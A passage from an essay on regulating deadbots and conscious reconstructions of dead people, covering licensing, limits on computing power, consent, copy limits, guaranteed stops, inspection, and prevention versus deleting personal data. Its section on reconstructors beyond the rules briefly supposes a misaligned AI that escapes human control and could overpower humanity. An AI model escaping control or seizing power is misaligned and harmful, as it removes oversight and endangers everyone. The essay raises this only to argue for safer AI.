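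Shi and DiFranzo want companies to let affected people demand a review and to document a chain of authority for each bot, from its creation to its end. Current products are far from this. Of the 93 they examined, 82 gave the public little information about how to object, and 77 gave little about deletion or export. A man who finds a bot of his mother online would often not know where to complain.

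Their survey also suggests that companies could avoid a licence by selling general-purpose tools instead of memorial services. Twenty-three of the products were tools for building personas or companions, or for cloning voices and images, which anyone can use to imitate the dead. A licensing law limited to memorial services would miss these tools, but one broad enough to include them would cover every company that sells a voice cloner. Companies abroad could ignore either law until somebody blocked their payments.

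Being able to retire a deadbot matters even when the dead person consented to it. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine an elderly parent who secretly pays for a 20-year deadbot subscription as a gift to the family. After the funeral, one of the adult children receives a stream of emails in the parent's voice and wants nothing to do with the deadbot. The children can't suspend the service without breaching the contract their parent signed. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose that companies offer dignified ways to retire a deadbot, perhaps with a digital funeral. To protect the dead person too, the company would have to delete the model and the uploaded data, not just close the account.

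### Computing power

Governments could require chip makers and cloud companies to check who their customers are and what they run. This can't do much about deadbots, because a model with 8 billion weights, each rounded to 4 bits, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. Existing rules on computing power mostly concern training, which a sideload doesn't require. For example, the European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

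Restricting computing power might be a better way to control conscious revival, depending on how much a mind needs. Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), estimated that simulating a brain would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second with simple model neurons and 10<sup>22</sup> with detailed ones. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain can do, though not necessarily to copy how it does it. A powerful data-centre chip from 2023 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second.

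| Operations per second for one mind | Chips needed at normal speed | Chips needed at 10,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 million | 100 billion |

If the highest estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind is right, only a large state or company could run even one, and inspectors could find its data centres by their electricity use. If the lowest is right, a hobbyist could run one on hardware that fits in a cupboard. Running a mind faster takes more chips, which makes it easier to detect, so a sadist working in secret would probably have to run a victim slowly. But chips keep improving, so any threshold that is safe today will eventually be too high.

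*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2013) argues that brain emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are still slow, because it would change society more gradually. The same would be true for hostile revival, since authorities would have time to write rules while running a mind was still expensive. But an early start would also give abusive states the technology sooner.

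### Rules for a running mind

The safety of a conscious reconstruction depends on whoever controls the computer running it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe several ways such a mind would be more vulnerable than a human. Its owner could copy it quickly and exactly, or delete it and immediately replace it with a newer model, and competition might lead to vast numbers of short lives. On fast hardware, it might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe.

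*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* warns that protecting digital minds naively could be disastrous for humanity. If every copy had the same claim to public resources as a human, whoever made the most copies could direct most of those resources to their copies. A limit on copying would therefore protect living people as well as digital minds. The summary also describes the principle of *substrate non-discrimination*, which holds that it makes no moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or chips if it works in the same way and has the same experiences. A law based on this principle would treat torturing a revived person as torture.

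In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman assign a duty of care both to an AI's developer and to anyone who starts a particular copy of it. They say an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. But they don't think consent is enough, because a maker could design an AI to consent, or find one unusually compliant mind and copy it in huge numbers. Revived people face the same problem, since an exploiter could edit a person until he agrees to everything and then copy that version.

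The document sets out principles and isn't a draft law. One of its authors apparently called it "the wreckage of an abandoned book project" in a discussion under *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. Another participant feared that such modest principles might be the most humanity could agree on.

A law to protect revived people would need at least four safeguards:

- **Consent.** Nobody may run a mind without permission. The dead can't answer until somebody runs them, so the law would have to rely on what they said while alive and treat silence as refusal. This would protect people who left no directive, but it would also end the hopes of those who wanted revival and never wrote it down.
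- **Limits on copying.** The host would register each copy and encrypt it so that it runs only on approved machines. A thief who found a way to decrypt it could still copy it without anybody noticing.
- **A guaranteed stop.** The approved machines could require fresh authorisation every hour from an independent trustee, who would withhold it if the revived person asked to stop. The mind would then stop by default. The trustee would need a private line to the person, because a host who carries the messages can change them.
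- **Inspection.** Independent experts would check that the other safeguards worked and that the host hadn't altered the person's wishes.

All four depend on computer security. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, points out that anyone with access to an emulation's computer could erase or change its mind, so for an emulation, software security is the same as personal safety. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if people can keep computers secure, and that open research would then make it safer still. But if computers are easy to break into, openness may increase the danger, because criminals would have both the software and access to stolen machines.

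"Lena", a short story qntm published on their website in 2021, shows how a person could lose control of copies of their mind without a villain. It is written as an encyclopedia article about a 2031 scan of Miguel Acevedo's brain. Acevedo agrees to the scan, which is the first to run successfully, but researchers later share the file without his permission. He goes to court to stop them, and American judges rule that he has no right to control its use. By the time the article is written, copies of him have lived for more than 150 billion years in total, mostly as workers who don't know what has happened to them.

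The story is fiction and isn't evidence of what courts would do, but it illustrates why consenting to a scan doesn't settle how others may use the copies. *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) notes that qntm has since written that the story isn't about uploading but about how businesses already treat workers they never have to see. That reading makes careless companies seem a more likely danger than personal enemies, since nobody in the story needs to hate Acevedo to mistreat him.

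### How often would inspectors have to look?

Inspectors visit prisons every few months or years, which is useful because prisoners experience time at the same rate as inspectors. A mind running at 10,000 times normal speed would live through 10,000 years between annual visits and about 27 years between daily ones. Even hourly checks would leave it alone for nearly 14 months at a time, so only continuous, automatic monitoring could protect it.

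Monitoring would also have to cover private computers if a single chip could run a mind. The authorities would need software on every capable machine to report what the machine was doing. A government could use the same software to find out which citizens were writing to journalists, and a dictator who inherited it would almost certainly use it that way. The monitors would also have to look inside the revived person's mind to tell a happy life from a tortured one, so they would violate the privacy of the person they were protecting.

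This is a strong objection to universal inspection, but narrower kinds are possible. A government could monitor only large data centres, where most fast minds would have to run. It could also limit how fast anybody may run a human mind, so that ordinary inspections would be frequent enough. Chips could produce a signed record showing that they ran only approved software, without revealing the content. None of these measures would find a single slow mind running on a hidden computer. Whether to accept that gap depends on how many hidden minds there would be and how much freedom people would have to give up to find them. No such mind exists today, so surveillance now would reduce people's freedom without rescuing anyone.

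### Reconstructors beyond the rules

Courts can seize companies' assets, and most states care to some extent about treaties and their reputation. But a state that tortures its living prisoners won't admit inspectors to look for reconstructions of dead people, and a misaligned AI that has escaped human control has no licence for regulators to revoke.

Licences, like directives, work only on those who obey them. Withholding chips, archives or dangerous models works more like deletion, because even those who ignore the law need them to reconstruct someone. Export controls could make revival more expensive for an abusive state, and good security could stop it from obtaining private papers held in libraries. But a rich state can make or smuggle chips, and an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity could take whatever it wanted. Allowing only licensed institutions to keep the tools for revival would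 also make those tools easier for a government to seize if it later became abusive.

The more promising approach is to stop these reconstructors from gaining such power. This means building advanced AI systems that do what people intend, preventing dictators from controlling them, and protecting them from theft. People have far bigger reasons to want this than fear of revival, since a hostile superintelligence would threaten everyone alive.

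Prevention also has an advantage over deletion in the expected-value formula, where being reconstructable is worth B − C − H (the value of benevolent revival minus the dangers from careless and hostile reconstructors). Deletion lowers all three terms. Prevention that lowers H by a fraction *f* adds *f* × H and leaves B intact. In the earlier invented example, B is 1, C is 0 and H is 0.1, so being reconstructable is worth 0.9. Deletion that halves all three terms reduces this to 0.45, while halving H alone raises it to 0.95. Prevention therefore helps even people who would be better off keeping their records. A safer future might also contain more benevolent reconstructors, which would raise B.

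Prevention also protects many more people. Suppose, for illustration, that all 8 billion people alive face the same small risk of hostile revival. Someone who halves their own risk by deleting records does as much good, counting everyone equally, as someone who lowers everyone's risk by one part in 16 billion. If 10,000 people together lowered everyone's risk by 1 per cent, each person's share would be one millionth, which does as much good as halving the risk for 16,000 people. Prevention would also help the dead, who can no longer delete anything.

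Several things weaken this comparison. Most people have no obvious way to make AI safer, and some well-meant efforts might make it more dangerous. A reduction of one part in 16 billion is also too small to measure, whereas anyone can see that a diary has burned. And for a person who cares only about their own fate, cutting their own risk by half is a far larger benefit than cutting it by a millionth.

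Prevention might also fail. If a hostile AI takes over in 2060, it will be too late to start deleting data, but a diary its owner burned in 2030 will still be gone. Using both defences reduces the danger more than using either alone. If prevention halves the danger and deletion independently halves what remains, a quarter of the original danger is left.

Limiting the personal data available for reconstruction takes time that could go towards keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands, so it makes sense to take the quick precautions and be selective about the rest. Someone who fears revival could spend a weekend destroying private papers, closing old accounts and deciding not to publish a sideload. It would be harder to justify spending years trying to erase a public archive that strangers have already copied.
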